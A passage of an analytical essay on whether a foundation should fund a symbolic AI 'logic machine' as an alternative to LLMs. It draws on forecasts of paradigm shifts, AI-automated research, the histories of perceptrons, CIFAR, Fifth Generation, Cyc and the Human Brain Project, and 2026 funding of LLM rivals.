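The "expected" wait here must be the median, because the formula makes very long waits so likely that the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, instead assumes a mean proportional to age. If the mean remaining wait equals the time elapsed, the probability of waiting longer than t becomes (T/(T + t))². The median wait for another transformer then falls from nine years to 3.7, and the 25% point falls from three years to 1.4. Two reasonable readings of the same rule therefore give waits that differ by a factor of more than two.

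The choice of event makes an even bigger difference. The first and last rows below give the results of Alexander's formula for two other events on his list.

| An advance as large as | Years since, in 2026 | Median wait | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 8 months |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 5.3 years |
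| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | about 70 years | about 23 years |

Alexander uses the middle rows, which is fair to critics such as LeCun, who want to replace LLMs but keep deep learning. The logic machine would have to replace neural networks altogether, so the last row is the closest match, and it gives the logic team very little reason for optimism.

People also recognize landmarks only in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a good way to translate text, and few people would have started counting the years to AGI from its publication. Its successor may already have been published and read by hardly anyone. The next advance of that size may not be the one AGI requires, so the chance that the right idea arrives within three years is lower than 25%.

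Alexander thinks the waits are probably shorter than he estimates, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will increasingly help them. But most of the new researchers work on LLMs, so this growth does less to speed up ideas from outside LLM research. His calculation is a good reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, though it is much too rough to use for setting a budget.

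### Where a stalled laboratory would get its ideas

Alexander also expects any stall to be short, with only a few months of confusion before one of the proposals "lying around" lets scaling continue. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and the companies now have the computers to do that. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also think true paradigm shifts will probably come after current methods hit a ceiling.

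The leading laboratories won't fund such proposals while scaling works, so many of them must come from universities, public agencies, donors and start-ups. If all of these stopped funding alternatives because of Alexander's argument, the laboratories would eventually find very few available.

An idea in a paper costs almost nothing to produce, but a laboratory in a hurry also needs working code, evidence that the method improves with size, and people who know why the earlier versions failed. The history of linear attention gives some idea of how long these take to develop. An ordinary transformer compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The difficulty is deciding what to keep in the summary.

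*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An et al., 2026) traces linear attention from a 2020 paper. In 2021, researchers found a link to older work on memories that can correct what they have stored. In 2023 they made the method's summary of earlier text fade at a fixed rate, and in 2024 they let the rate depend on the text. Kimi Delta Attention, a version from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, followed in 2025. This development took five years, even though the method replaces only one component of the transformer.

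Nobody was in much of a hurry, though, because ordinary transformers kept improving. Once training models to reason at length clearly worked, the field adopted it within months. A laboratory whose progress had stopped would surely develop a promising idea in less than five years, but "a few months" is believable only for a proposal that researchers have already tested in small experiments for years.

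*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also points out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. A full training run can take three months or more, so testing four candidates one after another could take a laboratory a year.

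Companies could raise billions for a promising replacement as soon as they needed one, but they couldn't buy back the years of early work. Suppose LLMs have a 20% chance of stalling, a particular project has a 5% chance of supplying the replacement if they do, and its early work would then save two years. On average it brings AGI forward by

0.2 × 0.05 × 2 years ≈ 7 days

If there is a 5% chance that neural networks stall and a 1% chance that the logic machine team has the answer, funding the team would bring AGI forward by about nine hours on average. Someone who thinks AGI will be worth trillions of dollars a year might happily pay $2 million for that, but a 1% chance that one small team can solve the whole field's problem seems generous.

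### Waiting for AI to do the research

AI could soon do much of this early work itself. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include senior people from both companies, say that the possibility of fully automating AI research within a few years should be taken seriously.

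The foundation might therefore do better to keep its $2 million and have AI test the logic design later for much less. Suppose programming makes up 60% of the team's four years, and the rest goes on deciding what to build and understanding the results. If AI tools in two years' time make programming ten times faster and change nothing else, the project will take

4 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1.84 years

A team that waited two years for these tools would finish slightly before one that started now without AI, at less than half the cost.

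But no sensible team would start now without AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, although the company suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. If programming is already four times faster, the logic project takes

4 × (0.4 + 0.6/4) = 2.2 years

Waiting two years for better tools would then save another 16% of the cost but delay the result by more than a year and a half. The foundation can therefore get most of the saving without waiting, and it should ask why the team still wants four years and $2 million.

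Waiting would be much more attractive if AI could soon take over the other 40% of the work, but its record there is weaker. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic tested its models on speeding up the training code for a small AI model. In April 2026, its best model achieved about a 52-fold speed-up, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. But people still mostly chose which problems to work on.

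Models also show signs of improving judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly. Better evidence is scarce because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes, benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and not generating or ranking research ideas.

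### Architectures that AI has already found

AI has already designed new architectures with little human help. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system of LLM agents that proposes a design for linear attention, writes the code, trains a small model and uses the result to choose its next proposal. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat the starting one, DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the previous best results under the same conditions. Of the five they then trained at 1.3 billion parameters, the best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

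The agents had summaries of about 100 human papers. When the researchers had an LLM trace where the ideas came from, it attributed 52% to those papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original thought. For the 105 best designs, it attributed only 7% to original thought. These designs mostly combined familiar components and rarely used exotic ones, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

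In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a search that used far fewer experiments and a much stronger model. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering, and a budget of 80 attempts. They used a bandit rule with an exploration bonus to choose which copy would try next. The best design adds a second, simpler memory to an existing form of linear attention and updates it before the main one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat its starting point in every category of test. The gains were modest. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, and an older design had already reached 53.9%.

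Without the different backgrounds, the search made no progress after its 22nd attempt and achieved about half as much improvement as it did with them. Each version ran only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that many copies of one model tend to try similar ideas, and that even a thousand automated researchers might not widen the range of ideas a field explores.

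Both systems searched among designs similar to the transformer. Liu and colleagues required every candidate to keep the rest of the network unchanged, so their agents could not have proposed a logic machine even if one would have worked better. Neither result shows that AI can find a very different design without human help.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suspect that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers make a model run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. Progress could then come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55%, and even eliminating its use of computing power would only halve the total. Once the easy gains were gone, a new architecture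 could become the most valuable remaining discovery.

On present evidence, AI mainly speeds up research on LLMs and their near relatives, partly because the people with the most agents work for companies that sell LLMs. A donor could instead pay for agents to search among symbolic systems. A similar search by Xu and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Somebody would first have to devise a test that a program could score and that a weak system couldn't cheat. Designing that test is a good use of money now, because it would make every later search cheaper.

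The same automation could also shorten the time available. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. That figure has been rising, but it would have to reach about 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing held it back. Shortages of computing power, long training runs and tasks that AI can't do might well slow it, but if they didn't, a four-year project run by people would have almost no chance of finishing in time.

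### If AGI comes late

Progress could also be slower than the staff forecast. Genewein and colleagues say that the current paradigm may equally reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. Anthropic says progress could stall until something replaces the transformer, though it thinks this is unlikely.

A funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive should weigh a project's return under each possible date, not just the average date. The project in the earlier example costs 1 and needs more than seven years to pay off. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in three years and a 20% chance of arriving in twenty, the project returns nothing in the early case and 7.5 in the late one. Its expected return is therefore 1.5, which makes it worth funding, even though the average arrival time of 6.4 years would be too short for it to pay off.

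It might be better still to wait. A funder could hold the money for five years and pay for the project only if AGI hadn't arrived. In the late case that would leave ten years of payoff, worth 5 on average. With q as the chance that AGI is late, and ignoring interest, the two plans are worth

fund now: 7.5q − 1

wait five years: 5q − q = 4q

Funding now is better only if q is above 29%. At 20%, it is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.8.

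However, these figures are based on the same 5% chance of success whether AGI comes early or late. If AGI is late, the most likely reason is that LLMs fell short, which would make an alternative more likely to matter. If the project's chance of success is 10% in the late case, funding now is worth 2.0 and waiting is worth 1.8.

Waiting also works only if there are still symbolic researchers to fund in five years. The logic team's one-year, $500,000 test would keep the group together and give the staff a result with about four years left on their own forecast.

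## What past funding decisions in AI show

Funders of AI have had to choose between a favoured method and its rivals several times since the 1950s. People who want the field to pursue a wider range of methods usually cite the case of neural networks, which were for decades an unfashionable alternative to symbolic AI. A small Canadian programme then backed the people who made them the favourite.

### What "Perceptrons" proved

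In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network, to the press in Washington. The US Office of Naval Research was paying for it, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field. After seeing 30 or 40 squares, it was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that this perceptron could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size, because it compared pictures only by how much they overlapped.

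Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out the limits of such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Consider one unit that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. The four possible pairs of inputs require

b ≤ 0

w₁ + b > 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights will work.

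Rosenblatt's machines also had fixed detectors that looked at parts of the image and passed their results to the adjustable unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one of its detectors looks at all the points. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that look at more points as the image grows.

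A network with a second layer of adjustable weights can easily compute exclusive-or. Researchers already knew this in the 1960s, but had no good way to train networks with several such layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about these networks, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right. It became clear that they were wrong once backpropagation caught on in the 1980s.

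### Whether the book ended the funding

According to the popular account, *Perceptrons* stopped research on neural networks for over a decade. Minsky encouraged this account in 1981, when he said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book put a stop to them. Papert admitted in 1988 that he and Minsky had acted partly because they thought perceptrons were a waste of research money.

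Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that much of the funding for neural networks had ended before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for its neural network in 1966 and moved into robotics. Bernard Widrow, who led another group, had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who helped to fund AI at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI.

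A colleague at Cornell, however, recalled that Rosenblatt received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work with a direct military use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Rosenblatt's other work, on memory in rats and on astronomy, may explain some of the difference. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without leaving his own account.

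In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official story grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to make symbolic AI look legitimate. Papert also came to distrust the story, and in *One AI or Many?* he remarks on the "fairytale resonances" of his part in it. In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of its victory, not a cause. That seems too strong, because nobody in 1969 could train a deep network well, and better rhetoric wouldn't have changed this.

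Still, the victory distorted later judgements. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. Competitors were scarce partly because they had received so little funding. Alternatives to neural networks may have a weak record today partly for the same reason, which would make that record weaker evidence against them.

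Neural network research also survived better outside the United States, and often outside AI. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain all worked on it in the 1970s. Much of it moved into neuroscience and psychology, where a network could be worth studying even if it never led to an intelligent machine.

### The Canadian bet

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 and joined a programme on AI and robotics at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded non-profit. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, the programme began in 1983 as the institute's first and produced work on computer vision and knowledge representation. CIFAR was therefore not funding only neural networks. Hinton said in 2019 that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019).

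Backpropagation had revived neural networks by then, but the revival didn't last. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton recalls that neural networks were "wiped out again" in the 1990s, when other methods worked better on the modest data sets of the time.

In the early 2000s, about 15 researchers, including Hinton, met Mel Silverman at a hotel in Vancouver to ask for money. Silverman was a physician who recommended new programmes to CIFAR. Most computer scientists thought the group's idea was crazy, but Silverman liked their ambition and persistence, and noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke. He persuaded CIFAR to give them about $10 million, presumably Canadian, over ten years.

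CIFAR's programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, began in 2004. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were early members. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes its aim as finding out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and building machines that learn in similar ways. In 2005 the programme started a week-long summer school, with 28 participants. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which raises money partly by telling this story. The Canadian government's research council had also supported Hinton since 1987, so CIFAR was never his only funder.

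A 2012 result changed most people's minds. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Training took five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Hinton's slides, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple had "all bet the farm" by 2015.

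CIFAR had spent little, about $1 million a year, but this covered only part of what the result required. Fei-Fei Li's team had collected the images, and purchases by video game players had funded the chips' development. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had won image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011. Without CIFAR, deep learning would probably have arrived a few years later.

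### Programmes that did not reach general intelligence

Other unconventional approaches received far more money.

| Programme | Years | Money | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to the mid-1990s | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) by 1992 | Logical inference on parallel computers |
| Cyc | From 1984 | About $200 million | Common sense written as rules |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €607 million | Brain simulation and neuroscience |
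| OpenCog | From 2008 | No published total | Logic, program search and other methods combined |
| Numenta | From 2005 | Private, no published total | Networks modelled on the neocortex |

The Fifth Generation project was funded by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and run by an institute called ICOT. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from knowledge bases as the core of future computing. ICOT therefore designed parallel computers to run logic programs. Olazaran reports a figure of $850 million at the launch. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and says the project employed about 100 young engineers. An encyclopedia entry, *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives slightly under ¥57 billion, or $320 million. These yen totals nearly agree, and the dollar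 totals differ mostly because Ishikawa's assumes 130 yen to the dollar and the encyclopedia's about 178.

As Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged its economic impact to be "probably close to zero". He thought this was the wrong test for basic research and that the impact would probably become enormous, but more than thirty years later it hasn't. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also defend the project as basic research for the benefit of the international community. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the planning process its most valuable part, which is a modest benefit for a project that cost over $400 million.

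The project did produce parallel machines and new programming languages, and it alarmed other governments into spending more on computing. One American response was MCC, a research consortium that hired the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to build Cyc.

Lenat built Cyc to give a computer the knowledge that everyone has and nobody writes down. His examples include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). He expected that once Cyc had enough of these assertions, it would learn by reading and carry out scientific experiments by itself. In *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu counts 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years of work over 40 years, but finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu writes that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough but "it never came" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Obituary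 for Cyc*).

Cyc is a better test than most failed projects because Lenat got roughly what he asked for. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. He ended up with twice the person-years and 120 times the rules. His company, Cycorp, was secretive, so outsiders can't be sure how well the system worked, but a company with a general intelligence would have had little reason to hide it for decades. Cyc found some commercial uses. *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how it identified a possible case of insider dealing after inferring from an organizational chart that two people who had once sat next to each other must know each other.

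The Human Brain Project is harder to judge because it had several aims. Its founder, Henry Markram, had spoken of simulating a whole human brain within a decade, but the project never simulated one. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* notes that its initial aims in 2013 included tools for understanding the brain and its diseases, and that it received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU.

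The Human Brain Project had substantial by-products. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) lists over 3,000 publications, more than 160 free digital tools, a detailed brain atlas, models of individual patients' brains for treating epilepsy, and a German spin-off that sells AI. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* adds advances in neuromorphic computing. Helmholtz represents German research centres and the Commission funded the project, so neither was likely to call it a failure. But the funding did produce neuroscience, at a cost of about €200,000 per publication if the tools are not counted.

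OpenCog and Numenta aimed more directly at general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, started OpenCog as an open-source system in which logical inference, program search and other methods share one store of knowledge. It relied at first on small grants and volunteers. SingularityNET, a related organization, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017, but only some of this paid for AGI research. OpenCog's software has been used in biology and robotics, and its developers are now building a successor called Hyperon.

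In *Transcript of Currents 072*, a Jim Rutt Show interview from the GPT-3 era, Goertzel correctly predicted that chatbots would fool ordinary people in casual conversation within a few years. He also argued that deep networks only recognize surface patterns. He gave the example of a model that, when asked how to get a big table through a small door, suggested a table saw, as though this were a saw for cutting tables. Current models no longer routinely make such mistakes. But Goertzel never dismissed deep learning altogether, and thought that networks could be a significant part of an AGI.

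Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta after making his name in handheld computers, paid for much of its research himself. He believes that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses one general method throughout, and that engineers can copy it. Numenta has published theories of how this method might work, sold software that detects anomalies in data streams, and used its research on sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, to run ordinary transformers faster. Its most practical contribution to AI may therefore have been to help the dominant approach, large neural networks.

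### Two explanations of who wins

Rich Sutton explains results like these by arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he describes a pattern that has recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and a method that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes theirs. In 1997, for example, the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

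Cyc shows why built-in knowledge has trouble keeping up. Doubling its 2,000 person-years of work would take another 2,000 person-years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows over the same 40 years by a factor of

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

and a method that can use the extra power improves without anyone writing more rules.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time, and ordinary processors are bad at this. Hooker cites a Google system from 2012 that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, among other things. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

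Olazaran described an earlier case of hardware favouring one approach to AI over another. In the 1960s, symbolic researchers had privileged access to digital computers, which suited their step-by-step programs, while Rosenblatt's machines relied on analogue components just as industry was abandoning them.

Sutton and Hooker disagree about how much a funder can learn from a failure. If Sutton is right, the history is strong evidence against any method that depends on people writing down what they know. But a method may have failed only because nobody made a chip for it, if Hooker is right, and this problem has become worse now that manufacturers design their chips around neural networks. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so a small grant can't pay for a fair test of an idea that needs a new chip.

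The Fifth Generation project partly tests Hooker's argument because ICOT built hardware especially for logic, and logic still didn't succeed. Hooker could point out that mass-produced processors improved so quickly that they overtook most specialized machines of the period, but those processors also ran logic programs well. Unsuitable hardware is therefore a poor explanation for symbolic AI's lack of success. It is a much better explanation for the limited success of neuromorphic designs and very sparse networks, which graphics chips handle badly.

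"The Bitter Lesson" is also compatible with funding many alternatives. Program search and evolution can both use almost unlimited computing power, so a funder who accepts Sutton's argument should reject Cyc but could consider either one. Sutton doesn't expect LLMs to win in the end.

Hooker has become more sceptical of scaling itself. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that adding computing power to training is an increasingly unreliable way to improve models, and points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. This is good evidence that better data and training methods matter, but little evidence about alternatives to deep learning, because the small models are transformers too. Hooker has also co-founded a company, Adaption Labs, to build AI that keeps learning from experience. Sutton has much the same goal, although he and Hooker started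 from very different readings of history.

### Whether more money would have helped sooner

If neural networks were always the right approach, underfunding them may have delayed progress by decades. One way to check is to estimate how long earlier computers would have taken to train AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its training required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

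| Year | Leading computer | Operations per second, at best | Time to train the 2012 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | CDC 7600 | 36 million | 440 years |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | 1.9 billion | 8 years |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | 1 trillion | 6 days |

These times are optimistic, because real programs rarely reach a machine's top speed and the older machines had far too little memory. No plausible grant to Rosenblatt could have produced the 2012 result. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him while at ONR, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about custom hardware, arguing that a parallel network needs a lot of silicon, while early computers were designed to use as little of it as possible.

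By 1997 the computing power for deep learning existed in ASCI Red, but the US government had built that machine to simulate nuclear weapons, and nobody had collected ImageNet. A funder with a lot of money and extraordinary foresight might have brought deep learning forward by several years. However, Japan's ministry funded a neural network programme in the 1990s that produced no such breakthrough, though the encyclopedia entry says its funding was similar to the Fifth Generation's. Money on that scale evidently wasn't enough without the data, cheap chips and a few technical tricks.

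Small grants for theory might have done more. Backpropagation needs little more than calculus, and Paul Werbos had described how to use it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. If researchers had adopted the method then, their networks would have been small but still useful. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits. Training took three days on a workstation, and banks later used the network's successors to read cheques.

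Denicoff thought that any programme makes 80–90% of its progress within a few years, and said he had often heard researchers plead for one more year and one more million dollars. His scepticism was reasonable for the large machines Rosenblatt wanted. But applying the same reasoning to Hinton would have ended his support long before 2012, even though continuing it cost very little.

### One famous success and an unknown number of failures

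Hardly anyone would remember the CIFAR meeting in Vancouver if neural networks had failed. This is survivorship bias, in which a sample that contains mostly winners makes success look easier than it was. The failures in the table above don't correct the bias, because people remember those programmes for their size or their promises, while small failures leave fewer traces. A success rate of one in six calculated from the table would therefore be meaningless.

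The right denominator is the number of unfashionable AI projects that funders have backed with small sums, and nobody has counted them. If each costs $10 million and one in N succeeds, the cost of a success is

N × $10 million

which is $1 billion if N is 100 and $10 billion if N is 1,000. Either would be a bargain for the whole of deep learning. But CIFAR probably bought only a few years' head start, so a fair comparison should use the value of those years. That could still be worth billions, though the case looks much weaker if N is 10,000. It also depends on keeping the bets small. At the price of the Fifth Generation project, one success in 100 would cost about $42 billion.

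CIFAR also chose better than a funder picking unpopular ideas at random. By 2004 Hinton had helped to make backpropagation famous, and LeCun's networks had read millions of cheques. Neural networks were out of fashion, but they were already used in a working product, and there was a plausible reason to expect them to improve with more data and faster computers. A proposal with similar evidence deserves much better odds than one that has little in common with neural networks in 2004 except being unpopular with experts.

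The team with the logic machine is using an approach that was once the favourite, which weakens any comparison it might make with Hinton's group. Symbolic AI had decades of support from ARPA, computers built for it in Japan, and 2,000 person-years of work on Lenat's Cyc project. The team would need to show that something important has changed since then. It could argue that LLMs can now write and check the rules that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. Otherwise the foundation's $2 million would fund another attempt at what Cyc tried, with 1% of Cyc's budget.

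## Who funds alternatives today and what they have produced

The logic team could tell the foundation that nobody else will pay for their kind of work, and they may well be right. The case for funding alternatives in general also depends partly on their being neglected, but several critics of LLMs raised about a billion dollars each in 2026, so it is no longer obvious that they are.

### How narrow AI research has become

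The most careful attempt to measure this predates ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before publication. They picked out the articles on AI and had an algorithm sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, of which they discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in several ways. A simple balance measure shows how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are:

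D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is larger when the two appear less often in the same papers, and the sum runs over every pair of topics.

On both measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017, and some versions of the analysis show a decline after that. Diversity probably rose even as deep learning took over the field because the measures are based on topics rather than methods. A field with one method can therefore score higher than a field with two. Suppose half of a field's papers apply neural networks to images and half apply them to translation, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. The index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If 95% of papers are about neural networks and 5% are about logic, at a distance of 0.9, the index is only 0.043. For a funder looking for alternatives, a more useful result from Klinger and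 colleagues is that topics typical of symbolic AI made up a shrinking share of the work.

They also repeatedly compared 1,000 random papers that had company authors with 1,000 that didn't. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. A second test covered 188 organizations and adjusted for how much each had published. Only five of its 18 versions showed a difference that would rarely arise by chance, though companies were narrower in all five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft, so a foundation can't count on getting variety by funding a famous university.

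The data end a few months after GPT-3 appeared. Senator's count of AAAI paper titles covers later years and shows a steep rise in papers on LLMs, from two to 264. However, AAAI accepted about 3,000 papers in 2025, so more than nine in ten titles didn't mention LLMs. Many of those papers probably used LLMs.

### Private money for rivals to LLMs

Investors now fund several of the approaches that LLMs seemed to be crowding out. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed round ever in Europe. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Transformer gives figures for three more companies, and Nichols (2026), in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures,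 Sequoia Capital*, reports an investment in a sixth.

| Company | Known funding round | Approach | Distance from LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | Learning by trial and error, without human data | Still deep learning |
| AMI Labs | $1.03bn | World models that predict summaries (JEPA) | Still deep learning |
| World Labs | $1bn | World models of three-dimensional space | Still deep learning |
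| Odyssey | $310m | World models that generate video | Still deep learning |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5m | LLM combined with symbolic reasoning | Hybrid |
| Oak Lab | Undisclosed | Learning that never stops | A neural network with new learning rules |

The disclosed sums total about $3.45 billion, and 99.6% of that went to companies whose systems would satisfy the deep-learning claim. The remaining 0.4% went to a hybrid that contains an LLM, so none of the money went to anything like the foundation's logic machine.

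Even the companies most critical of current methods have a lot in common with LLM developers. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes Silver's company as "anti-LLM", but the company will train its systems on the same kind of hardware that LLM developers use. When Sutton left his previous company to start Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said the field needed fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his co-founder Khurram Javed say in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that they are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. This would be far more efficient than current systems, since a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train LLMs, can draw 700 watts, but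 it would still be a large neural network.

Ineffable and Oak are also less independent of each other than they look. Silver and Javed were both Sutton's students, and both companies want agents to learn from experience. The venture firm Flying Fish invested in both, and one of its partners has since joined Ineffable. If learning from experience needs far more computing power than anyone can afford, both companies will probably fail.

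Smaller companies are also pursuing alternatives. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to develop program search guided by deep learning. Pathway, which raised $10 million in 2024, is developing a network inspired by how neurons connect in the brain. Liquid AI raised $250 million the same year for what it presented as a departure from the transformer, although its later models include some transformer-style attention layers.

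Some of the money counted as funding for "world models" probably goes to companies doing other work. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

### Public programmes

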